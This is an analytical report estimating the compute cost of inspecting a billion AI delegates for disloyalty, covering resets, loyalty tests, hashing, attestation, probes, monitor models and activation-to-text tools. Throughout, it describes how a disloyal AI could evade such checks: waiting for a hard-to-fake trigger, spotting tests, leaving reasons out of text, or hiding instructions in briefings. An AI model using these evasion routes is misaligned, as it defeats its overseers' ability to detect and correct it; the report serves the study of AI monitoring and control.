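# The cost of inspecting billions of AI delegates, and what sampling audits can do

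## What it means to inspect AI delegates, and an example to calculate with

An AI delegate is a running AI system that acts on behalf of a central authority. It might assess taxes, steer a patrol drone or supervise other AI systems. This report calls the authority the regime, whether it is a person, a government or another AI. Researchers who study how long a political order could last once AI does most of its work have suggested that a regime could keep its delegates loyal by inspecting them, which means checking their stored parameters, their internal computation or their behaviour under test for signs of disloyal goals. Inspection itself takes computation. For a billion delegates, the amount could be trivial or more than the regime can supply, depending on how thorough each check is and how many delegates are checked.

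### Why a ruler's agents are a problem

Rulers have always had to act through other people, and those people have often brought them down. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose manner of exit he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. The count leaves out rulers who died in office or left by a regular procedure, so it shows how leaders were forced out but not how likely insiders are to turn on a ruler. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that power stays somewhat spread out because even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce. Loyal AI workers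 could remove that constraint, but AI workers could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

Economists call the general difficulty the principal–agent problem: a principal delegates work to an agent whose interests or information differ from the principal's own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) divided the resulting costs into monitoring, bonding and residual loss, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their analysis to AI agents. For software, bonding means building in constraints that limit what the agent can do. Residual loss is the value still lost because the agent decides differently from how the principal would have decided. Inspecting delegates is a monitoring cost. A regime that spends less on inspection should expect more residual loss, and if that loss could include a coup, the smallest inspection budget may not give the lowest total cost.

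Agents can exploit the gap in two ways, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) carries over from microeconomics to AI. One is hidden action, such as an employee shirking when nobody can measure effort. The other is hidden information, such as when the seller of a used car knows it is a bad one and the buyer does not. An AI system that exploited hidden information would behave well until it had gained trust and autonomy, and use them later. This is harder for an inspector to detect, because records of past conduct may expose a delegate that is already working against the regime, but they hold no trace of one that is still waiting. Only a staged test or an examination of its internals could reveal that delegate.

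Such inspections are possible because delegates are software. A regime cannot copy a loyal general, but it can copy a delegate as many times as it has hardware to run the copies. It can also pause a delegate mid-task, restore it to an earlier state, run it through thousands of invented situations and record every number it computes. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, infers from copying alone that a firm staffed by copies of one AI would have no principal–agent problem among its workers. Patel is only "25% sure" of the general picture, and the inference has a gap, because every copy inherits any concealed goal in the original and the copies begin to differ once they work on different things. The essay also predicts a sharper conflict at the top, between an AI management that knows everything about the firm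 and shareholders who know no more than they do now. A human ruler with AI delegates would be in much the same position as those shareholders.

### The scheme of *AGI and Lock-in*

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, works out how an institution might use these properties. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and ask whether an institution built from it could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. Their claim is about what would be feasible, and they leave largely open whether anyone will do it.

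They plan for the danger that a delegate's goals will drift. Digital error correction can keep a stored goal intact almost indefinitely, but it doesn't prevent changes that arise when a system correctly processes new experience. A delegate has to learn facts and adjust its habits to be useful. If its goals are entangled with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, some of that learning may change them. The institution would therefore give little power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to systems close to a state it has tested.

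The scheme relies mainly on resets. The institution tests a system thoroughly, lets it run for a while, then returns it to the tested state. This leaves less time for drift and makes testing easier, since the testers need to consider only short histories. (Shulman had earlier sketched a related arrangement for brain emulations, in which an organisation copies workers from a trusted original and deletes them after a spell of work.) Resets suit jobs that need little accumulated context. For jobs that need more, such as long research projects, the scheme adds hierarchical supervision, in which systems with less exposure to the material watch systems with more. The supervisors may not be able to judge every step, but they could stop a catastrophic one. A research delegate, for example, would think about its subject at length but need approval for each new insight or design from copies that had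 spent much less time on it.

Testers also run loyalty tests, which simulate situations that a delegate may meet, especially high-stakes ones such as a crisis in which it holds a pivotal position or a colleague whose behaviour it ought to report. If the testers are at least as capable as the delegate, they should notice any flaw that would give the simulation away. The more extreme tests could be expensive, so the institution would begin with cheap ones and escalate as suspicion grew. Some inputs, though, are impossible for any tester to produce. A disloyal delegate could behave perfectly until it received a signal that is easy to recognise and very hard to produce, such as the prime factors of a sufficiently large number. Events that unfold over years are also difficult to test because simulating them costs too much.

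For that reason the scheme also relies on transparency tools, which read a system's internal computation. They might show that a delegate is trying to work out whether it is in a test, which Forethought regards as a warning sign. They might also let testers edit the delegate's beliefs to convince it that the situation is real. And a supervisor could watch selected parts of a delegate's cognition for a change of goals without being exposed to the argument that caused the change.

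Inspectors could compare a delegate's goals with the institution's goals, which may be very complex. Or they could check only that the delegate intends to do what a central interpreter of those goals wants. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman lean tentatively towards the narrower check. It covers whether the delegate can predict the interpreter's rulings fairly well and whether it is motivated to follow them. Anyone can test the predictions against actual rulings, but testing the motivation requires inspection. A delegate that lacks this motivation is disloyal.

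The three acknowledge that they have no argument that identifies and excludes every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually reach a high degree of transparency if it were willing to pay for it and to choose its systems partly for being interpretable. But their example of success is a team at OpenAI that came to understand a small part of one neural network after a great deal of work. They also note that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and may do so for AI systems too. They argue that constant surveillance would take a small fraction of productive capacity, but this argument mostly concerns watching humans. They do not calculate how much computation it would take to watch the delegates themselves.

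### Weights, activations, tokens and FLOP

We can take the units for calculating the cost of inspection from present language models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Its weights are the fixed numbers produced by training. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular input, so they change from task to task. Each distinct set of weights is a version. Any number of delegates can run the same version, but they differ in their running state, which consists of their context, memory and anything they have learned since being copied.

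The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Processing a token involves roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter that takes part, which gives the usual rule of thumb:

*computation per token ≈ 2N FLOP,*

where N is the number of active parameters. The word "active" is there because some models send each token through only a portion of their weights. The rule leaves out the extra work of relating a token to a very long context, so it runs low for delegates that keep long histories in view.

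Training costs more per token, because after each forward calculation the computer has to work backwards to find how every weight should change, and this takes about twice as much computation again. Hence

*training computation ≈ 6ND FLOP*

for a model with N active parameters that trains on D tokens.

### What an inspection can establish

An inspection either flags a delegate or doesn't, and two probabilities describe how good it is. The detection rate, d, is the probability that it flags a disloyal delegate. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a loyal one. At this scale, the false-alarm rate can matter more. Suppose that 1,000 delegates in a billion are disloyal and that an inspection has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Inspecting everyone would flag 900 disloyal delegates along with about 10 million loyal ones, and the regime would still have to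 tell them apart. The detection rate is also hard to measure, because inspectors need delegates they already know to be disloyal, and disloyalty built in for the test may be easier to find than disloyalty that arises by itself.

No present method certifies a model's goals. Inspectors can copy every weight of a model and still not know what it is trying to do. In a position paper that reports no new experiment, Rauba and colleagues argue that even full access to an agent's internal states would not ensure that we could reliably infer its intent, partly because the parameters carry out computations that are hard to reverse-engineer and partly because the reasoning a model writes down need not be the reasoning that produced its answer. A legal analysis, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), likewise treats what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports this accurately as an open scientific question.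 Any estimate of the cost of inspection is thus an estimate of the cost of partial evidence. More computation may improve that evidence, but no amount can currently make it certain.

The cost itself is easiest to judge as a proportion. The verification share is

*computation spent on inspection ÷ computation the delegates use for their work.*

At a share of 1%, the regime uses one FLOP on checking for every hundred that its delegates use on their tasks, and at 100% checking uses as much compute as the tasks themselves.

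### An example regime

The figures below describe an invented regime. They are assumptions chosen to be round and easy to rescale, and they forecast nothing. (The notation 1e13 means a 1 followed by 13 zeros.)

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Delegates | 1 billion |
| Active parameters per delegate (N) | 100 billion |
| Working speed | 50 tokens a second, without pause |
| Computation per token (2N) | 2e11 FLOP |
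| Computation per delegate | 1e13 FLOP a second, about 3.2e20 a year |
| Computation of all delegates | 1e22 FLOP a second, about 3.2e29 a year |
| Training one version from scratch | 1e27 FLOP |

Forethought estimates that a machine with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips can perform between 1e15 and 1e16 FLOP a second. At full use, one such machine could run between 100 and 1,000 of these delegates, so the whole workforce would need between one and ten million machines.

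The training figure of 1e27 FLOP is a separate assumption. By the 6ND rule it would correspond to about 1.7e15 tokens, an enormous amount for a model of this size, so it is best taken as a generous allowance for everything that goes into a new version. All the delegates together still use that much compute in about 28 hours, whereas a single delegate would need about three million years. An inspection that would take far too much compute to justify for one delegate may therefore be practical if its result holds for every delegate of a version.

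Assuming that the delegates work without pause somewhat understates the verification share. If they were idle half the time and each inspection cost the same as before, the share would double.

A regime with a given budget can use four inspection strategies, alone or in combination. With a verification share of 1%, for example, the budget is 3.2e27 FLOP a year. Full inspection spreads this over every delegate, which leaves 3.2e18 FLOP for each. An inspector model of the same size as the delegates could process about 16 million tokens with that, while a delegate handles 1.6 billion in a year. Random sampling inspects a few randomly chosen delegates in much more depth. If the regime draws one in a thousand each year, it can use 3.2e21 FLOP to inspect each delegate drawn, ten times the computation of that delegate's own work for the year, but the other 999 go unexamined. Risk-targeted audits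 (an audit is a deep inspection of one chosen delegate or version) are more likely to select delegates with more power, longer histories or odd behaviour. Layered inspection addresses the risk that the inspectors, which are also AI systems, may be disloyal. Inspectors check the delegates, further inspectors check those inspectors, and so on up to a group small enough for the regime to check directly.

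## Counting what has to be inspected: copies, versions and running states

Inspecting a billion delegates may not require studying a billion minds, since many delegates can share a version. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters) that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. The work was credited to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, so there were presumably far fewer sets of weights than agents. The example regime's billion delegates are about 33,000 times as many, but they could still share only a few versions.

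Inspectors can study a version once, for all the delegates that run it. A copy is that version's weights as they sit on a particular machine, and the inspectors only need to know whether it is identical to what they studied. They have to examine running states delegate by delegate. This gives a formula for the yearly cost of inspection:

*cost = V × cost per version + M × cost per identity check + M × k × cost per state check*

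V is the number of versions the inspectors study in a year, M is the number of delegates (N already stands for parameters), and k is the number of state checks per delegate per year. The cost per version covers everything the inspectors do to the weights, including building tools to read their internals. The cost per identity check covers confirming that a delegate runs the declared weights, and inspectors incur it each time they repeat the check. The cost per state check covers examining what one delegate has accumulated since it was copied.

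The table applies the formula to placeholder values, on the assumption that the regime spends as much on studying a version as on training it, and that in each state check an inspector model the same size as the delegates reads a million tokens of context and memory.

| Term | Assumption | FLOP a year | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | One version | 1e27 | 0.3% |
| Identity checks | One per delegate per day | 3.7e24 | 0.001% |
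| State checks | One per delegate per week | 1.0e28 | 3.3% |

State checks cost ten times as much as everything else combined. With a total budget of 1%, the regime could run one state check about every five weeks. The version term is small only because V is 1, and just over three version studies a year would use up the whole budget.

### What a hash costs and what it proves

The identity check uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Inspectors hash the version they have studied and keep the result. If a copy's hash matches, its weights are identical to those of the studied version.

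At two bytes per parameter, a delegate's weights fill 200 gigabytes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, needs a few dozen simple operations per byte. Assuming 50, hashing the weights takes 1e13 operations, as many as a delegate uses to process 50 tokens, or one second of its work. (These are integer operations, so the comparison with FLOP is loose.) Encryption speed gives a rough guide to the time needed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that one processor core can encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes a second, which would cover the weights in 14 seconds. Hashing is usually slower, but the regime can split the file and hash the pieces on many cores at once.

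Even the 0.001% in the table is probably too high. Delegates on the same machine could share a single set of weights in memory, so the regime would have to hash only one copy per machine, or between one and ten million copies in total.

A matching hash doesn't show that a version is loyal, because exact copies of a disloyal version match too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing commercial AI services, uses matching hashes to show that nobody has tampered with the recorded data, and recomputation to show that the provider carried out the calculation correctly. The regime needs both, because a machine could store the approved weights and run different ones.

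### Showing which model ran

Attestation is one way to close that gap. Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment, an enclosure that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware signs a measurement of the software it loads at launch, and a remote inspector who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature. If that software hashes the weights before loading them, the signature covers the model too.

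Asad and Grunseid measured how much such enclosures slow computation by running the same workloads with the protection on and off, on one host with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput when running models, standard software lost 30–40% in unfavourable configurations, and training lost 10–13%. The delays came from encrypted communication, not from the chips' arithmetic. Each instruction from the host to a chip took about 12 microseconds longer, and traffic between chips also had to be encrypted. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an apparent interest in a low figure, and their measurements exclude start-up time and attestation itself. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested an attestation layer on slightly older chips and found that it added no overhead to running a model inside an enclosure.

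A loss of 1–3% is at least as large as the regime's entire 1% budget and about a thousand times the loss from daily hashing. Much of it comes from preserving secrecy, so a regime that owns its data centres and only wants to know which model is running might lose less.

The other way is to recompute some of the delegates' outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this to catch thieves who smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its ordinary replies. The operator logs every input and output, and the random seed used to choose among likely tokens. An isolated server then re-runs a random sample of the inputs on a trusted copy of the model, and staff investigate any large difference from the logged outputs. The system depends on a log that nobody can rewrite, a trustworthy verification server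 and a sample that an adversary can't predict.

Recomputation rarely reproduces an output exactly, because chips add numbers in varying orders and round them differently. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens still match when the seed is shared. With 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had swapped in a version with its weights rounded to four bits. Detecting a subtler change in numerical precision took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. Recomputing 5,000 tokens per delegate per day would put the regime's verification share at about 0.12%. The share of machine time would be even lower, because a verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this gives three to five times the throughput of generating the text, and Rinberg and colleagues estimate three to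 ten times.

Recomputing a random sample of replies works well for detecting that a model has been replaced entirely. It works much less well against a model that behaves differently only on a rare signal, since its other outputs would match. If auditors recompute 1% of replies at random, a single reply triggered by that signal has a 99% chance of going unexamined.

Several methods try to get more information from each token. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations. The method detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its own experiments, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold missed small changes such as rounded weights. They also object that a fingerprint shows only that a text is consistent with a model, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run the approved model over it and submit the resulting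 fingerprint.

Other methods avoid repeating the whole calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks random paths through the network from output back to input. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) checks a model's attention step, in which it relates tokens to one another, 11 to 20 times faster than the method's trusted processor could recompute it. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove mathematically that a computation was correct without a re-run, but they are much slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is too slow to keep up with a delegate that produces 50 tokens a second.

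Rival states face a harder version of this problem because they also want to hide things from each other. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think a serious effort could let states verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation within a few years, partly by installing purpose-built hardware. A regime that inspects its own data centres has no such secrets to protect, but if delegates maintain the logs and the verification servers, it has to decide who checks those delegates.

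### Shulman's tested original and Hanson's reply

State checks are the largest item, so inspection is easier when there are fewer running states worth checking. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a way to achieve this for emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. An organisation saves one emulation and tests copies of it exhaustively, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Every copy starts with the motives and loyalties of the saved original, so the results initially hold for all of them. Experience could later change their values, but the copies consent to being deleted before that can happen, and fresh copies replace them. Shulman thought this method could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force with billions of ideologically uniform copies, and warned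 that it could also make permanent totalitarianism possible.

In terms of the formula, the scheme puts a lot of effort into one version and sets k close to zero. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that copies working on different tasks adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations back into one mind. The single copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist would be. Hanson also doubted that values can easily be separated from the rest of a large mind. If parts of a system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could be "quite expensive".

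Hanson's evidence for this is that species and human organisations enforce shared values fairly well in small groups and much less well in large ones. But no firm or nation has been able to restore its members to last week's state, so the comparison is weak evidence about delegates that live for a day, though more worrying for those that work for years. He would instead let copies keep their own interests and coordinate through property rights, contracts and trade. That may suit an economy, but it doesn't help a regime that fears a coup, because the enforcers would also be delegates.

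Hanson does accept that all the workers in some range of tasks might be copies of one intensely trained emulation. In a regime with AI delegates, the number of job types would then determine V. With 10,000 types, each with its own weights, each version would have 100,000 delegates, and a 1% budget spent only on versions would provide 3.2e23 FLOP per version. That is as much computation as 1,000 delegates use in a year, but only about one three-thousandth of the 1e27 FLOP assumed above for studying a single version.

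### How long a delegate should live

Frequent resets use extra computation, since each fresh copy has to relearn what its predecessor knew. If a delegate reads a briefing of 200,000 tokens after every reset, this takes up 4.6% of its computation with daily resets and 0.7% with weekly resets. Keeping the delegate running and reading a million tokens of its state would take 23% daily or 3.3% weekly. Resets therefore take less computation than inspection whenever the briefing is shorter than the material an inspector would have to read, provided that little drift can happen between resets.

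The comparison leaves out whatever doesn't fit in a briefing. A delegate partway through a long negotiation or research project may have picked up habits and half-formed ideas that it couldn't write down in full. Shulman's answer was to take a new snapshot once an emulation has learned what the job requires, and to use copies of that snapshot for short subtasks. The regime would have to inspect each snapshot, but it could spread that work over all the delegates that start from it. If a million delegates start from one snapshot, a check that reads a million tokens works out to one token per delegate. Briefings need inspection too, especially when earlier delegates write them, because a disloyal delegate could use one to pass instructions to its successors.

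### When delegates keep learning

Some delegates may learn by changing their weights on the job rather than by adding to their notes. Each of them then becomes a separate version, and its hash stops matching even if nobody has tampered with it. In the worst case V rises from one to a billion, and a 1% budget covers no more than 16 million tokens of inspection per version a year, the same amount that each delegate would get under full inspection.

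The regime can limit this by pooling what delegates learn. Every week, it could train one updated version on their combined experience and send it to everyone, which makes 52 versions a year. If it studied each with 1e27 FLOP, the verification share would still be 16%. But each version would be mostly the same as the previous one, so the inspectors could look only at the changes.

Researchers call this model diffing. It usually compares a parent model with a fine-tuned child, which has been trained further on narrower data. The difference may be manageable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuned models' parameters stay remarkably close to their parents', and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing capabilities instead of creating new ones.

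*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on three recent methods that need no knowledge of the training data. One subtracts the parent's weights from the child's and extracts the directions in which they changed most. Another averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text. The third, *Diff Mining* (2026), uses only the models' outputs and ranks the tokens that the child has become more likely to produce. Inspectors can also reuse tools built for the parent. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more readable features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on reading models' internals, describes training the parent's autoencoder further on the child, in stages that help separate the effects of the new weights from those of the new data.

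Running parent and child over the same billion tokens takes 4e20 FLOP, slightly more than one delegate uses in a year. Fifty-two such comparisons would take a negligible share of the delegates' total computation. A billion of them, one for each privately learning delegate, would take more computation than all the delegates' work, although using a million tokens apiece would bring the share down to about 0.13%. These figures leave out interpreting the differences, which may take more computation than finding them. *Diff Mining* describes earlier methods as either computationally prohibitive or poor at explaining complex fine-tunes. More elaborate tools may not be worth the extra computation. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved method, in which a language model describes the behavioural differences, performed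 about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders.

No one knows how often such comparisons would catch disloyalty. In much of this work, researchers plant narrow changes, such as false facts or forbidden words, and then look for them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that even the recent methods' scores can't be compared directly, because one measures how often a method flags individual inputs that set off a hidden behaviour and another measures how well an AI agent describes what a whole model learned. A delegate whose goals have shifted over months of varied work would be a different and probably harder case.

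The regime could also check how the child model was trained. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer saves the model's state at regular intervals and commits to hashes of these checkpoints. After the commitment, a verifier picks training segments at random and re-runs them to check whether they end in the states the trainer claimed. Re-running 1% of the segments takes about 1% of the compute used for training. This would make it hard to hide much undeclared training, but it can't show that the declared training was harmless.

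Comparing a new version only with its parent also assumes that the parent is loyal, and a slow drift could pass 52 weekly comparisons because no single step looks suspicious. The regime should therefore also compare each new version with the last version studied in full, which would roughly double a very small cost.

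## What one inspection costs and what it catches

The yearly cost formula used placeholder figures for studying a version and for checking a running state. The real methods described below range from about 20,000 FLOP for each token a delegate processes to billions of times as much. They also look for different things, so a method that uses more compute doesn't always have a higher detection rate.

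Some of these figures depend on the delegate's number of layers and its width. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and between layers it represents the token as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. Suppose the example delegates have 80 layers and a width of 10,000. The usual approximation for a model's parameter count, 12 × layers × width², then gives 96 billion, close to the 100 billion assumed earlier.

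### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations while the model runs. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as a sign of the property in question. To train one, researchers collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, run the model on both, and adjust the weights until the totals separate the two groups. The delegate computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per number:

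*computation per token ≈ 2 × layers read × width FLOP.*

A probe on a single layer of an example delegate takes 20,000 FLOP per token, a ten-millionth of the 2e11 that the delegate uses. A probe on all 80 layers takes 1.6 million FLOP per token, or 0.0008% of the delegate's compute, slightly less than the daily hash checks. Each probe tests for one property, but the regime could run a hundred different probes on every layer with 0.08% of the delegate's compute.

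McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured what such a probe can catch. They trained several kinds of probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to recognise conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on invented conversations and tested them on six other collections, mostly of real text. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high-stakes case above a randomly chosen low-stakes one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best probes averaged more than 0.91, about level with language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters that used roughly a million times as much computation to read the same conversations.

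The results looked weaker than that average when the alarm threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. The best probe then caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery because the writer mentioned "emergency exit doors", and prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering" could get past it. A few dozen labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved the probe's scores considerably, which should help a regime that can label its own delegates' work.

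A more recent comparison found a smaller gap in accuracy and a similar gap in computation. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested how well four kinds of probe and two text-reading monitors spotted harmful answers from a 32-billion-parameter model under jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.982. The best text monitor, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, reached 0.996 but used about 760,000 times as much computation as one of the probes.

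The saving depends on reading the activations while the delegate produces them. Guan and colleagues warn that replaying a finished text through another model to obtain activations requires a full forward pass. In their replay tests, that meant running the 32-billion-parameter model, which takes eight times as much computation per token as Qwen3Guard. Replay was also less reliable, because the probe that had scored 0.982 fell to 0.844 on answers from a much smaller model and to 0.784 on answers from a small reasoning model.

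If the regime replayed all its delegates' work through a model of the same size, its verification share would be 100%. Saving the activations for later would hardly be easier. At two bytes per number, one layer of one delegate produces a megabyte a second, so a billion delegates would produce a petabyte a second. The regime therefore has to decide in advance which probes to run, and it can apply a probe invented next year to this year's work only by re-running a sample of that work.

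A good threshold can be hard to set even for a monitor with a high AUROC. Guan and colleagues used 51 safe answers to choose a threshold that would give 5% false alarms, but at that threshold the probe flagged 19% of the safe answers in the test. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance, so by that rule the sample is too small to rely on. On two other test sets, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64% and 72% of such cases with the same 5% target.

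False alarms also add up when a monitor runs continuously. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. A probe that gave one verdict per 1,000 tokens would give 1.6 million verdicts a year on an example delegate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a loyal delegate would set off 16,000 alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 1%, the regime would need a false-alarm rate of about six in a billion per verdict. None of these experiments measured how much a probe still catches at a threshold that strict.

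Even confirming that a threshold is strict enough takes a lot of data. To be confident to a level of 1 − δ that the false-alarm rate is no higher than α, testers need at least

*m = log δ ÷ log(1 − α)*

independent cases that they know to be harmless. For a rate of 5% with 95% confidence this is 59 cases, but for a rate of one in a million it is about 3 million. Running that many cases would take very little of the regime's computation. The difficulty is that the testers must already know that the delegates in them are loyal, and that many copies working on similar tasks aren't really independent.

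None of these probes was designed to detect disloyalty. McKenzie and colleagues list scheming by the AI itself as something future probes might detect. Such a probe would have to be trained on examples of disloyal thinking, and it could respond only to what the delegate represents at that moment. A delegate waiting for a rare signal may not think about its plans while it assesses taxes, so a probe could run on every token for years without detecting anything.

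### A second model that reads everything

The regime could instead have another language model read whatever its delegates read and write. A monitor with P parameters costs

*2P FLOP per token.*

The verification share would be 100% with a monitor as large as the delegates, 10% with one a tenth of the size, and 1% with one that has a billion parameters. The share of machine time would be lower, as with the recomputed outputs in the previous section.

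Long texts cost more than the rule implies. McKenzie and colleagues give a fuller formula for a text of S tokens:

*S × (2P + 2 × layers × width × S) FLOP.*

The second term is the compute needed to relate each token to the ones before it. For a monitor the size of an example delegate, it adds 8% on a text of 10,000 tokens, but on a text of a million tokens it brings the total to nine times what the simple rule gives. The state checks in the previous section used the simple rule for a million tokens, so they would take nine times as much compute if the inspector read the whole state in one piece. Some models reduce the second term by limiting most layers to a fixed number of preceding tokens. If five layers in six were limited this way, the total for a million tokens would be a little over twice what the simple rule gives. The inspector could also read the state in pieces of 10,000 tokens,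 but might then miss a plan whose parts are far apart.

How much a monitor detects depends on its size and training. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, probes did better than monitors with a billion parameters, so a regime that could devote only 1% to continuous monitoring would do better to use probes than to have a small model read everything. Qwen3Guard did beat the probes, but it was an eighth of the size of the model it watched, and the same proportion in the example regime would put monitoring's share at 12.5%. A larger monitor isn't always better. When Guan and colleagues ran the monitors on answers still being written, Qwen3Guard caught 95% of the harmful ones, while a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained for the task caught only 58%. Probes and models that read the text tend to make different mistakes, so a cascade of the two can catch more than either alone on the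 same budget.

Unlike a probe, a reader can follow an argument, compare a report with the underlying records and notice that a favour makes no sense. But it sees only text, and a delegate that knows this can leave its reasons out of what it writes.

### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only the property it was trained to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool, developed at Anthropic, that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of ordinary language. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know beforehand what to look for.

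A natural language autoencoder has two modules. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under inspection, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from.

Training has two stages. At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation as an input. The researchers ask another model to summarise short texts by imagining what a language model would be attending to at the end of each, and they train both modules on pairs of activations and summaries. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each back into numbers, and the verbaliser earns more reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.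 Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reduce the error on the descriptions it receives. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to normal language.

The researchers measure success by how much of the variation among activations the round trip preserves:

*variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation).*

This is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two modules could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the plain meaning of the words.

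Each description takes many tokens to write, and this determines the price. If the verbaliser is as large as the delegate, then

*share of the delegate's work ≈ tokens per description × fraction of activations read.*

At 300 tokens per description, reading one layer's activation at every token would take 300 times the delegate's own computation. Reading one token in 10,000 would take 3%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report about 500 tokens per description, which raises those figures to 500 times and 5%. They consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, which an example delegate produces in 200 seconds. Another model then has to read the descriptions, which roughly doubles the computation if that model is also the size of a delegate.

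Training the modules takes little compute by comparison, at least for the regime. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1e15 FLOP a second per chip, that is at most 2e21 FLOP. Even if the example delegates needed ten times as much, the workforce would use that larger amount in two seconds. The first training stage would add to this, but the regime would have to run both stages only once per version.

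Descriptions can also contain invented details. In Anthropic's own account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one description of a rhyming couplet includes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Inspectors can catch such errors by checking the text, but they have no such check on claims about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than specific ones, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Checking for recurrence by reading ten neighbouring tokens at each sampled point would raise the 3% share to 30%.

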